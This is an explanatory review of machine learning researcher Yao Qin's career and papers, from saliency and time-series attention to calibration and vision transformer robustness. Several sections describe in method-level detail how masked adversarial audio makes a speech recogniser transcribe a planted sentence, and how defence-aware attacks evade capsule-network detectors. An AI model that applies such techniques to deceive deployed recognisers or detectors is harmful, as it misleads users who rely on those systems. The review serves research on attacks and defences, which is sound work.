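# Yao Qin: career and research from UC San Diego to UC Santa Barbara

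## Education, internships and appointments

Yao Qin is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). She studies robustness, which is how well a model works when its inputs differ from the ones its builders planned for. Her work matters to research on reliable AI because it covers both attacks and defences. As a doctoral student, she made recordings that cause a speech recogniser to transcribe the wrong sentence, and she built detectors for doctored images. At Google and then at UCSB, she also studied the more ordinary problem of how models perform on unfamiliar data when nobody is attacking them.

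An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, someone might change the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to see, causing a photo app to file the picture under dogs. In her doctoral dissertation, *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin writes the altered input as $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the clean input and $\delta$ is the small change. The attack succeeds if the classifier $f$ labels $x$ correctly but gives $x'$ a different label. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker has to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

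An attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can use them to calculate which small changes will do the most damage. A spammer could do this with a leaked copy of an email provider's filter. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters. A spammer might instead train their own filter, find messages that get past it, and send those, hoping they also get past the real one. The black-box tests in Qin's dissertation work this way, but they help the attacker by giving the substitute model the same architecture as the target, which a real outsider might not know.

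Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, and it can happen without an attacker. In UC Santa Barbara's *Jr. Faculty Bolster the COE* (2023), Qin gives the example of a self-driving car, which a mischievous adversary could mislead but which might also fail in unexpected weather. Snow, for instance, would be a distribution shift for a vision system that learned from sunny roads. In the abstract of a talk for the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), Qin argued that closely related methods can address robustness problems that look different. If so, it makes sense for one researcher to study both adversarial attacks and distribution shift.

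### The dated path

The dates below come from Qin's 2024 CV and, for the internships, from the list on Qin's UC San Diego web page.

| Dates | Position | Advisers or supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2011 – June 2015 | BS, Dalian University of Technology, China | Huchuan Lu |
| Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | MS in computer science, UC San Diego | Garrison Cottrell |
| Sept 2015 – Jan 2020 | PhD in computer science, UC San Diego | Garrison Cottrell |
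| June – Sept 2016 | Intern, NEC Labs America, New Jersey | Haifeng Chen, Dongjin Song |
| June – Sept 2017 | Intern, Microsoft Research, Cambridge, UK | Antonio Criminisi, Aditya Nori |
| Mar – June 2018 | Intern, Microsoft Research Asia | Jingdong Wang |
| July – Sept 2018 | Intern, Google Brain, Mountain View | Suharsh Sivakumar, Raghu Krishnamoorthi |
| Sept 2018 – Jan 2019 | Intern, Google Brain, Mountain View | Ian Goodfellow, Colin Raffel, Nicholas Carlini |
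| Apr – Nov 2019 | Intern, Google Brain, Toronto | Geoffrey Hinton, Colin Raffel, Nicholas Frosst |
| 2020 – 2023 | Research scientist, Google Research, New York | |
| Jan 2023 – | Assistant professor, UC Santa Barbara | |

Six internships take up roughly half of the doctorate. They also shaped what she worked on, since her topics tended to follow her hosts.

### Saliency, time series and medical scans

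Qin's first paper at a major conference dates from her undergraduate years. *Saliency Detection via Cellular Automata* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2015) is about finding the most important part of an image, which other programs can then track, crop or classify. Many methods of the time assumed that whatever lies along the image border is background, which usually works but fails when the object touches the edge.

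Their method begins by cutting the image into about 300 small patches of similar colour. It sorts the border patches into three colour clusters and scores every patch by how much its colour differs from those clusters, with nearby clusters counting for more. The result is a rough saliency map. The next stage is a cellular automaton, a system of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule, each using its own state and its neighbours'. Here the cells are the patches and the states are their saliency scores, between 0 and 1:

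$$S^{t+1} = C^* S^t + (I - C^*)\, F^* S^t$$

$S^t$ is the list of scores at step $t$. The matrix $F^*$ averages the neighbours' scores, giving more weight to neighbours of similar colour, and $C^*$ sets how much of its old score each patch keeps. The more a patch resembles its neighbours, the more its score moves towards theirs. So if part of a dog touches the border and starts out labelled as background, averaging with the rest of the dog raises its score.

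After 20 rounds the scores settle. Qin and colleagues were surprised that the same rule raised the maps from older and cruder methods to about the same accuracy, however poor they were at the start. They reported better results than existing methods on six public datasets. The rule assumes that an object's parts share a colour that differs from the surroundings, so it would work poorly on a camouflaged animal. *Hierarchical Cellular Automata for Visual Saliency* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2017), a journal sequel, added features from deep neural networks to the colour comparison. Lu and Cottrell, Qin's undergraduate and doctoral advisers, were coauthors.

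Cottrell came to San Diego in 1985 as a postdoctoral researcher with David Rumelhart, a co-discoverer of the backpropagation algorithm used to train neural networks, and joined the computer science faculty in 1987, according to UC San Diego's *Gary Cottrell*. He builds neural network models of mental processes such as recognising faces. In UC San Diego's *Computer Science Professor Honored for Cognitive Science Contributions*, he calls himself "a cognitive scientist collecting a computer science salary".

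Qin's next project, done mostly during the NEC internship, also took its idea from human psychology. In *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2017) drew on theories that human attention works in two stages, first picking out elementary features and then interpreting them. They wanted to estimate the current value of one series, the target, from its own past values and from the past and current values of many related series, which they call driving series. In the main experiment, the target is the NASDAQ 100 stock index and the driving series are the share prices of 81 companies in it. The task is difficult because some driving series matter more than others, and which ones matter can change from minute to minute. Older recurrent networks also lose track of what happened early in a long window.

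The model uses a separate attention stage for each difficulty. Attention here is a set of weights that add up to one and that the network recomputes as it runs.

The first stage weights the input series. An encoder, a recurrent network that reads the window one time step at a time, carries a running summary of what it has read so far. At step $t$ a small scoring network takes the summary from the previous step together with driving series $k$ and produces a score $s_k$. A softmax function turns the scores for all $n$ series into weights. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that a higher score always earns a larger share:

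$$\text{weight of series } k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The model multiplies each series' value at that step by its weight, and the encoder uses the rescaled values to update its summary. A company whose price carries little information at that step contributes little to the summary.

The second stage weights past time steps. The encoder produces one summary per step, $h_1$ to $h_T$, where $T$ is the window length (ten steps worked best). A second recurrent network, the decoder, scores each summary against its own current state and converts the scores into weights $\beta_t^i$ in the same way. It then combines the weighted sum $c_t = \sum_i \beta_t^i h_i$ with the target's previous known values and outputs its estimate. Training adjusts both stages together to reduce the squared error, so nobody has to specify by hand which companies or minutes are relevant.

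On the NASDAQ data, the full model had a root mean squared error (a measure of the typical miss that penalises large misses more) of 0.31 index points. The best score was 0.96 for a network with only the time-step attention and 0.39 for one with only the input attention, so most of the gain on this dataset came from weighting the companies. On a second dataset, indoor temperatures in a house, the full model's lead over the network with only the time-step attention was much smaller, around 15 per cent.

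The stock experiment shows that the network can work out a relationship among many simultaneous series, but it is poor evidence that the network can forecast the market. The model receives the 81 share prices for the same minute as the index value it has to estimate, and the index is a weighted combination of its members' prices. The test data also cover only about seven trading days' worth of minutes, all from December 2016.

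Qin and colleagues also ran a test close to her later subject. They shuffled the 81 price series to make 81 meaningless ones and fed the model all 162. It gave the shuffled series smaller weights, and its error was 0.42, against 0.33 for the same-sized model on clean inputs. They describe the two results as comparable and the model as robust to noise. That is a little generous, since the error was about a quarter higher, though it was still well below the rival models' errors on clean data. Random noise is also a mild test, because it isn't chosen to cause errors.

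In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Qin recalls chatting briefly with Christopher Bishop, who directed Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, at a conference reception in 2016 and hearing from him the next day about an internship. The internship led to *Autofocus Layer for Semantic Segmentation* (Qin, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2018). Segmenting a medical scan means labelling every point in it, for instance as bladder, bone or tumour. A network needs fine detail to trace a small gland and a wide view to locate a large organ, but the usual designs fix the mix of the two in advance.

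The autofocus layer lets the mix vary from point to point. It runs four copies of the same filter in parallel, each sampling the scan at a different spacing. Wider spacing covers more of the surroundings in less detail. A small attention network assigns four weights to every point, again through a softmax, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the four filtered versions. Because the copies share their parameters, adding more spacings adds no filters to train. The largest autofocus network had about 450,000 parameters, compared with 967,000 for a rival design that ran parallel filters without sharing parameters and simply summed their outputs.

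Qin and colleagues trained the networks on 86 pelvic CT scans from one clinical centre and tested them on 34 from another, which was in effect an early test under distribution shift. They scored the results by Dice overlap, where 100 means that the computer's outline matches the expert's exactly. Across six structures, the plain network averaged 70.9, the established system DeepMedic 78.9, and the best autofocus network 83.9. They reported no scores for unseen scans from the first centre, so the results show how the designs compared on unfamiliar data but not how much accuracy fell between centres. They had also resampled the second centre's scans to match the first's slice spacing, which removed one of the differences a deployed system would face. On brain tumours in MRI, the autofocus network's advantage was slight, and DeepMedic still outlined the enhancing part of the tumour better.

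### From Google Brain to Santa Barbara

None of this early work involves adversarial attacks, which Qin began studying at Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. She credits Ian Goodfellow, who had done some of the early work on adversarial examples, with sparking her interest in her dissertation topic and giving her the chance to work under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Her 2018 internship with Goodfellow contributed to her attacks on speech recognition, and her 2019 internship with Hinton contributed to her defences built on capsule networks. Cottrell chaired her dissertation committee, whose other members were Manmohan Chandraker, Kamalika Chaudhuri, Lawrence Saul and Zhuowen Tu.

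She then spent nearly three years at Google in New York, where she wrote papers on calibration, data augmentation and image models. In January 2023 she joined UCSB, where she added diabetes care to her research and became co-director of the REAL AI initiative. Her departmental profile, UC Santa Barbara's *Yao Qin*, still listed her as an assistant professor in May 2026.

Qin's best-known award is Rising Star in EECS (electrical engineering and computer science), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her CV and the UC Santa Barbara engineering college's profile, *Yao Qin*, date it to 2021. A later biography at the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) gives 2020. This is probably a mistake, because her MPI-SWS biography, written closest to the event while she was at Google, also gives 2021. The CV lists an honourable mention among the AI2000 most influential scholars in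 2022, and an Adobe Faculty Research Award and a UCSB faculty research grant in 2023. The AMIA biography adds an Early Career Abstract Award from the American Diabetes Association in 2025.

Qin's CV lists her Google post as ending in 2023, but her biography in ICLR's *Office Hours* (2024) and her personal website both list her as a senior research scientist at Google Research alongside her UCSB job. Her AMIA biography lists her employer as Google DeepMind, a different division. Most likely, her full-time job in New York ended when she joined the faculty, and she kept a part-time affiliation under a more senior title. But none of these biographies includes dates or hours for the second post, and the DeepMind label could reflect either a real move or imprecise wording.

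There is a smaller mismatch over her first degree, which is in electrical engineering on the CV and in communications engineering in the dissertation.

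## Doctoral research with Google Brain on attacks and defences

Qin's Google Brain internships led to three papers, one on attacking speech recognition and two on defending image classifiers.

### Hiding a sentence in a recording

In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker could alter almost any recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as a sentence of the attacker's choice. But listeners could hear the added noise, and the attack wasn't designed to work when the recording was played aloud and picked up by a microphone. Qin, Carlini, Ian Goodfellow, Garrison Cottrell and Colin Raffel, a Google Brain researcher, tried to fix both problems in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). Qin was the first author, and she and Raffel were the paper's contacts.

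The attack relies on auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds of similar pitch inaudible. The rumble of a lorry can cover a low hum, but not a bird's high whistle. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that a listener would not hear, as Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. An attacker can use it to add sounds that a listener would not hear.

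Qin and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second. In each window they found the loudest frequencies and calculated a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible. They then searched for a change $\delta$ to the recording that made this total as small as possible:

$$\ell = \ell_{net} + \alpha\,\ell_\theta$$

The first term, $\ell_{net}$, measures how far the recogniser is from producing the attacker's sentence. The second, $\ell_\theta$, measures how far the change rises above the masking threshold, and is zero if all of it stays below. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

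Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, so they worked in two stages. They first ignored masking and looked for a small change that produced the intended sentence. Then they removed the limit on the size of the change and reduced it to below the masking threshold, raising $\alpha$ when the attack worked and lowering it when it failed. The final change can be fairly strong wherever the original recording is loud enough to cover it.

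They tested this on Lingvo, then a state-of-the-art speech recogniser, with full access to its parameters. They took 1,000 clips from audiobooks and paired each with an unrelated sentence of similar length. In all 1,000 attacks, Lingvo transcribed every word of the planted sentence correctly. It transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the clean clips without a mistake, with 4.5 per cent of the words wrong overall.

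They then asked people recruited online whether they heard background noise in a sample of the clips. Listeners reported noise in 23 per cent of the altered clips and 19 per cent of the clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For clips made with Carlini and Wagner's earlier method, the figure was 66 per cent. In a harder test, listeners heard the clean and altered versions together and chose the more natural one. They picked the clean version 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So "imperceptible" is a fair description for someone who hears a clip once, but less so for someone who can compare it with the original.

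These clips all went into the recogniser as files. When Qin and colleagues passed them through a simulator that adds the echo of a room, the success rate fell to zero. They therefore built another version, using 1,000 random simulated rooms to find changes that worked in many of them. They tested it on 100 clips in 100 new simulated rooms. It succeeded a little over 60 per cent of the time without masking and 49.65 per cent with masking, though the second figure seems to cover only the 81 per cent of clips that they managed to make quieter without losing the effect. Listeners reported noise in 83 per cent of these quieter clips, compared with 6 per cent of the clean clips in the same test.

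Qin and colleagues state that the attack did not fully work over the air, and that it would have to do so to become a practical security concern. The version that worked every time required the attacker to have the recogniser's parameters and submit an audio file to it directly, so it wouldn't help someone trying to control a smart speaker from across a room.

At about the same time, Schönherr and colleagues used masking in a similar attack on Kaldi, a recogniser that combines neural networks with older methods. They reported success rates of up to 98 per cent. They also fed the audio directly into the recogniser.

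### Redrawing an image to check its label

The two defence papers use capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst had developed at Google Brain. A unit in an ordinary neural network outputs one number, roughly how strongly some feature is present. A capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers that you can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length represents how likely the feature is to be present, and its direction represents properties such as position or slant. A capsule network for reading digits ends with ten capsules, one per digit, and the longest arrow determines the answer.

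The 2017 design also included a second network, trained to redraw the input image from the capsule for the correct class, in order to improve classification. In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) used this second network to detect adversarial examples. Suppose an attacker slightly alters a picture of a 4 so that the classifier labels it 3. The redrawing comes from the capsule for 3, so it will probably look like a 3 or a blur. The input still looks like a 4, and the mismatch reveals the attack.

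Qin joined the project for *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, by Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020. The paper credits Qin and Frosst with equal contributions. The other authors were Sabour, Raffel, Cottrell and Hinton. The detector works in four steps:

1. The capsule network classifies the image $x$.
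2. The system sets every class capsule except the winner to zero, and the second network redraws the image from what remains.
3. The system measures the distance $d(x)$ between the image and the redrawing, by squaring the difference at each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
4. It flags the image as adversarial if $d(x)$ is above a threshold $\theta$.

Qin and colleagues set the threshold $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean images, so the detector wrongly flags about 5 per cent of them. Setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks, so the detector isn't tied to a particular kind of attack.

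They compared the capsule network with ordinary convolutional networks of the same size. One of these also had class-conditional reconstruction, meaning it redrew the image using only the units assigned to the predicted class.

They introduced the undetected rate to score the detectors. It is the share of all attacked inputs that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. Earlier papers had usually reported the share of adversarial examples that a detector caught, which can be misleading because an attack that fails to change the label does no harm even if the detector misses it.

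The detector did very well against standard attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One strong white-box attack made the capsule network give the attacker's chosen label 86 per cent of the time, and the detector caught essentially every case. The detector could also recognise inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. When fog obscured the digits, the capsule network misread 83.7 per cent of them, but the detector flagged almost all the errors.

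Standard attacks are a weak test, however, because they are not designed to avoid detection. A defence-aware attack is designed to defeat both the model and the defence. Frosst and colleagues had built one for DARCCC, and Qin and colleagues built a stronger one. It alternates between small changes to the image that make the wrong label more likely and small changes that bring the image closer to its redrawing.

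The table shows what their results mean for 1,000 MNIST digits under the targeted version of this attack.

| Result for 1,000 attacked digits | Capsule network | Convolutional network with class-conditional reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fools the classifier | 507 | 986 |
| Fools it, but the detector flags the image | 170 | 305 |
| Fools it and escapes detection | 337 | 681 |

The undetected rates are therefore 33.7 and 68.1 per cent. The capsule network did about twice as well, mostly because fewer attacks changed the label at all. Its detector was only slightly better at catching successful attacks, with 170 of 507 caught (34 per cent) against 305 of 986 (31 per cent). The detector may also have indirectly reduced the number of successful attacks, since the attacker had to give up some success to avoid it. The standard attack had fooled the capsule network 86 per cent of the time.

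The results were much weaker on SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers. The defence-aware attack fooled the capsule network on 82.0 per cent of all attacked images and did so undetected on 79.2 per cent, so the detector caught only about 3.4 per cent of successful attacks. The undetected rate for the convolutional network was 97.9 per cent.

### Making the attacker change the picture

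Qin and colleagues noticed that many of the SVHN images that got past the detector and fooled the capsule network into answering 0 really did look like a 0. They argued that the detector may be right to let such images pass, since a person might give the same answer.

The next paper, the preprint *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), made this the goal. Raffel, Cottrell and Hinton were again coauthors. A defence deflects an attack if the attacker can succeed only by changing the image so much that people also see the target class. The image is then no longer adversarial in the usual sense, because the network and people agree on what it shows.

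The new system flags an image if any of three detectors objects to it:

- The global threshold detector is the one from the previous paper. It flags an image that is too far from its redrawing.
- The local best detector redraws the image from every class capsule. It flags the image if a losing capsule gives a closer match than the winner.
- The cycle-consistency detector feeds the winner's redrawing back into the classifier, and flags the image if the label changes. An altered 4 that the network calls a 3 may produce a redrawing that the network calls a 4.

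To make the third detector usable, Qin and colleagues trained the network to give each redrawing the same label as the original image. On an otherwise identical network without this training, the detector wrongly flagged about a third of clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers also added capsules for the background so that the class capsule didn't have to account for the whole picture.

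They designed a new defence-aware attack against this system. On CIFAR-10, the attack fooled the classifier on 46.8 per cent of images, and it both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 28.9 per cent, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Defence-aware attacks on two rival detectors went undetected about 98 per cent of the time.

To test deflection, they asked people to label SVHN images. People saw the attacker's target digit in 69.7 per cent of the black-box attacks that had fooled the capsule network and escaped detection, compared with 14.3 per cent of successful black-box attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. This is the best evidence in the three papers that a capsule defence can force an attacker to make changes that people recognise.

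The share was lower for white-box attacks. Five people labelled each image, and the percentages are based on images that all five labelled the same way. It is unclear from the description whether images they disagreed on still counted in the total. If they didn't, fewer than 69.7 per cent of all undetected attacks were clearly deflected. The comparison slightly favours the capsule system, because its images had passed three detectors that check for a match with the target class, while the baseline images had passed none.

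Deflection was not reliable on CIFAR-10, and Qin and colleagues acknowledged that the attacked images did not consistently resemble the target class. They showed one convincing example for each class, but the limit on pixel changes for those examples was about three times as large as the one behind the 28.9 per cent figure.

### Do capsule networks rely on what people see?

In the ICLR paper, Qin and colleagues suggested that capsule networks use visual features closer to the ones people use. Their evidence included the altered house numbers and the pattern of mistakes on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Attacks on the capsule network worked much better between classes that look alike, such as shirts and T-shirts, than between classes that don't, such as bags and sweaters. Attacks on the convolutional networks didn't show this pattern.

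The capsule network seems to have made some difference to whether the altered images resembled the target class, at least on these datasets. The attack might produce some resemblance by itself, since it pushes each image towards a redrawing of that class, but the convolutional networks faced the same kind of attack and their altered images rarely came to resemble the target.

It is much less clear whether the finding extends to ordinary photographs. The detector compares images pixel by pixel, and two photographs of the same dog can differ greatly in their pixels. Frosst and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, and Qin and colleagues raised it again for ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs. They also thought that redrawing a whole scene from one class capsule "seems misguided", because an ImageNet picture often contains much more than the object that determines its label.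 The background capsules in the next paper were a partial answer, but neither paper tested the method on ImageNet.

A later attack weakened the case further. A capsule network has a routing step between its lower and final capsules. Each lower capsule produces a "vote" for every class, and the network repeatedly adjusts the weights of the votes until they agree. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that this step hid the information an attacker needs to calculate an effective change to the input, so they skipped it and attacked the average of the votes directly.

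On Fashion-MNIST, this raised the undetected rate against the ICLR paper's detector from 78.2 to 86.1 per cent. The convolutional network with class-conditional reconstruction had a rate of 81.2 per cent under its own defence-aware attack, so the capsule network no longer had an advantage on that dataset. Gu and colleagues confirmed that some of the undetected images had come to look like the target class. They tested only the single detector, not the three-detector system.

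Other work questioned whether capsules were responsible for the benefits. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) trained networks on ordinary digits and tested them on rotated, stretched and shifted ones. The original capsule network scored 79 per cent, while a simple convolutional network with fewer than half as many parameters scored 94 per cent. They found that class-conditional reconstruction helped a network learn meaningful features, but that other kinds of network could use it too. They did not judge adversarial robustness, because attacks and defences were still changing.

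The effect seen in the altered house numbers seems real and interesting, but the broader claim about human-like vision appears to go well beyond the evidence. Reconstruction may also have contributed more than capsules did.

### How researchers regard such detectors now

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) showed that detecting altered images is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it had seemed. Suppose a detector is reliable against changes up to some size $\epsilon$. Given an image with a change of at most half that size, one can search within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts and use its label. The search can succeed because the clean original is within that distance, and the label must be right because any image found is within $\epsilon$ of the original. A good detector can therefore be turned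 into a good classifier for changes half as large, though this classifier would be far too slow to use.

This gives a way to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Qin's were not among the 14, but the same calculation works for her CIFAR-10 result. Adding the 7.4 per cent error on clean images, the 5 per cent false positive rate and the 28.9 per cent undetected rate gives 41.3 per cent. The implied classifier would therefore be right at least 58.7 per cent of the time, well below the 79 per cent or so that the best real classifiers achieved at the relevant size of change. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it correct, especially since the attack was targeted and an untargeted one would have been easier.

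The 2026 paper *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them, and concludes that no existing defence is satisfactory across the attacks that matter in practice. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four detectors that rely on fixed scores, such as the classifier's confidence. Between 97 and 100 per cent of successful attacks got past them.

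Vashagh and Razavi-Far did better by training a second network on attacks aimed at it. On CIFAR-10, their detector still missed about 57 per cent of successful attacks that limited the change to each pixel. Qin's three-detector system missed about 62 per cent (28.9 out of 46.8) on the same dataset with the same limit. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks were different, but it suggests that the problem has not become much easier. The newer detector missed about 96 per cent when the attack limited the total change to the image instead.

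Defence looks more promising against some black-box attackers, who have to send a model many similar images to find one that works, because a detector can look for that pattern. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an attack designed to evade such a detector succeeded only by adding substantial noise.

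## Research at Google on robustness and changed data

At Google Research, Qin widened her work from deliberate attacks to include ordinary changes in the data a model receives in use, such as blurred photographs, or drawings given to a model trained on photographs. This fitted the aim of her MPI-SWS talk, which her CV dates to 2022, to connect these problems across different kinds of data and network.

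She did much of this work with the Google researchers Alex Beutel, Xuezhi Wang, Ed Chi and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. By August 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed six conference papers by Qin with Beutel, six with Wang, four with Chi and two with Lakshminarayanan. Some of the papers are about text, but the three main ones are about image classifiers.

### Confidence on easily attacked images

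A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model labels 100 photographs with 80 per cent confidence each, about 80 of the labels should be correct. Users can then check the low-confidence answers by hand, which doesn't work if the model is confident about everything.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into $K$ buckets by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bucket $B_k$, and averages the gaps, with fuller buckets counting for more:

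$$ECE = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|acc(B_k) - conf(B_k)\big|$$

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network's calibration is related to how easily it can be attacked in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. For each test image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network switch its answer, then ranked the images by the size of that change and split them into ten equal groups. The network tended to be much more confident than accurate on images where a tiny change was enough, while its confidence and accuracy nearly matched in the groups that were hardest to attack.

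Their explanation is that an easily attacked image lies close to the boundary between two classes, such as a cat picture that the network only barely classifies as a cat rather than a dog. Confidence should be low for such images, but neural networks are often overconfident about them. The pattern held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, except that predictions for the most easily attacked tenth of ImageNet images were relatively well calibrated, perhaps because the larger training set reduced overfitting.

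An ordinary training label demands complete certainty. For a cat photograph in CIFAR-10, it is 1 for cat and 0 for the other nine classes. Label smoothing, an existing technique, softens the label $p$ by spreading a share $\epsilon$ of it evenly over all $Z$ classes:

$$\tilde{p} = p(1-\epsilon) + \frac{\epsilon}{Z}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the label becomes 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each of the others. Standard label smoothing uses the same $\epsilon$ for every image. The new method, AR-AdaLS, sorts the training images into ten groups by how easy they are to attack and gives each group its own $\epsilon$. After each pass through the training data, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on the matching group of held-out images. If the network is 90 per cent confident but only 80 per cent accurate, the method lowers the target for the correct class by a small fraction of the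 gap. If confidence is too low, it raises the target. A borderline cat image might end up with a target of 0.91, while an obvious one keeps a target close to 1.

The attacks serve only to sort the images. The network trains on clean pictures, and the method isn't a defence against attackers.

The table gives calibration errors in per cent, where lower is better. The corrupted datasets add effects such as noise, blur and bad weather. Some columns use different networks, so fair comparisons are within each column.

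| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 2.5 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Same smoothing for every image | 1.1 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Four or five ordinary networks averaged | 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

The ranking by attack seems to matter, because without it the same automatic adjustment left an error of 9.6 on corrupted CIFAR-10, barely better than ordinary smoothing. Accuracy hardly changed. On corrupted CIFAR-100 it rose from 52.0 to 52.1 per cent, so the network made about as many mistakes as before, but its confidence better reflected how likely it was to be wrong.

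Averaging several networks worked better on corrupted ImageNet but took several times as much computation to run. When Qin and colleagues used the averaged predictions to set the soft labels, they got the best results in the table on both corrupted datasets, 4.4 and 4.0. Temperature scaling, a much simpler method, divides the network's raw scores by a single number after training. Its error on corrupted CIFAR-100 was 14.0, compared with 14.2 for the version of AR-AdaLS that ranks the images once in advance, which takes less computation, and 13.2 for the version that ranks them again during training. The main comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaves out temperature scaling, so it's hard to say how much better AR-AdaLS is on those datasets.

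In the later paper *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found no significant correlation between a model's adversarial robustness and its calibration. This doesn't contradict Qin's finding, which compares images within one model, but it means that a model that is harder to attack isn't reliably better calibrated. They also found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and accuracy on corrupted or stylistically different images. I would expect some correlation if these problems had a common solution.

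Later research has examined attacks on confidence itself. *CalCErt* (2026) points out that an attack can leave a classifier's answer correct while making its confidence badly wrong, and it calculates guaranteed limits on that error for medical images. In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), a network still recognised a slightly altered photograph of a Samoyed, but with only 2.3 per cent confidence.

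### Recognising shuffled pictures

The vision transformer, which was then a new kind of image network, cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds the patch's position, and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Early studies had found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks in some tests, and one suggested reason was that they take in an object's overall shape. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* by destroying the objects' overall shape. The paper, whose coauthors included Beutel, Wang and Lakshminarayanan, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022.

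Qin and colleagues cut images into squares, then shuffled the squares, turned each by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or covered the centre of the picture with squares from its border. A standard vision transformer classified 84.1 per cent of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. It still classified 57.8 per cent correctly when the photographs were shuffled in squares 32 pixels wide, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

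This is possible because each square keeps its contents. A shuffled picture of a dog still shows patches of fur, an eye and some grass, and in familiar photographs that may be enough to identify the dog. But these clues may fail when the picture changes, for instance when a cartoonist draws the fur with a few pen strokes.

To test this, Qin and colleagues trained a vision transformer only on shuffled images. On ordinary photographs it scored 79.1 per cent, just 5 points below the normal model. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object, it scored 17 points below the normal model, a loss of nearly half of that model's accuracy. A model can therefore do well on the standard test using clues that are much less useful for other kinds of images.

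Their remedy reverses the usual logic of data augmentation. Normally, developers alter a training picture slightly and keep its label, so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. In patch-based negative augmentation, the network also sees a scrambled copy of each picture and learns not to give the original answer for it. In one version, the intact dog has a label of 1 for dog, while its scrambled copy has a label of 0.001 for every one of the 1,000 classes. Another version pushes the predictions for the two pictures apart. Training minimises

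$$\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{neg}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the usual penalty for errors on intact pictures, $\mathcal{L}_{neg}$ is the penalty on scrambled ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

After this training, accuracy on scrambled images fell close to chance, as intended. The benefit on changed data was small. With rotated squares and equal labels, accuracy rose from 20.3 to 21.4 per cent on ImageNet-R and from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent on corrupted ImageNet. Most other gains were about one percentage point, and accuracy on ImageNet-R fell slightly in at least two settings, so the paper's word "consistently" is a little strong. Pre-training on a dataset about ten times larger raised a similar model's accuracy on ImageNet-R much more, from 23.0 to 38.7 per cent, and negative augmentation then added at most 0.9 points.

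One possible reason for the small gains is that a network can avoid the new penalty by learning to detect the seams between squares. It could then stop classifying scrambled pictures while still using much the same clues on intact ones.

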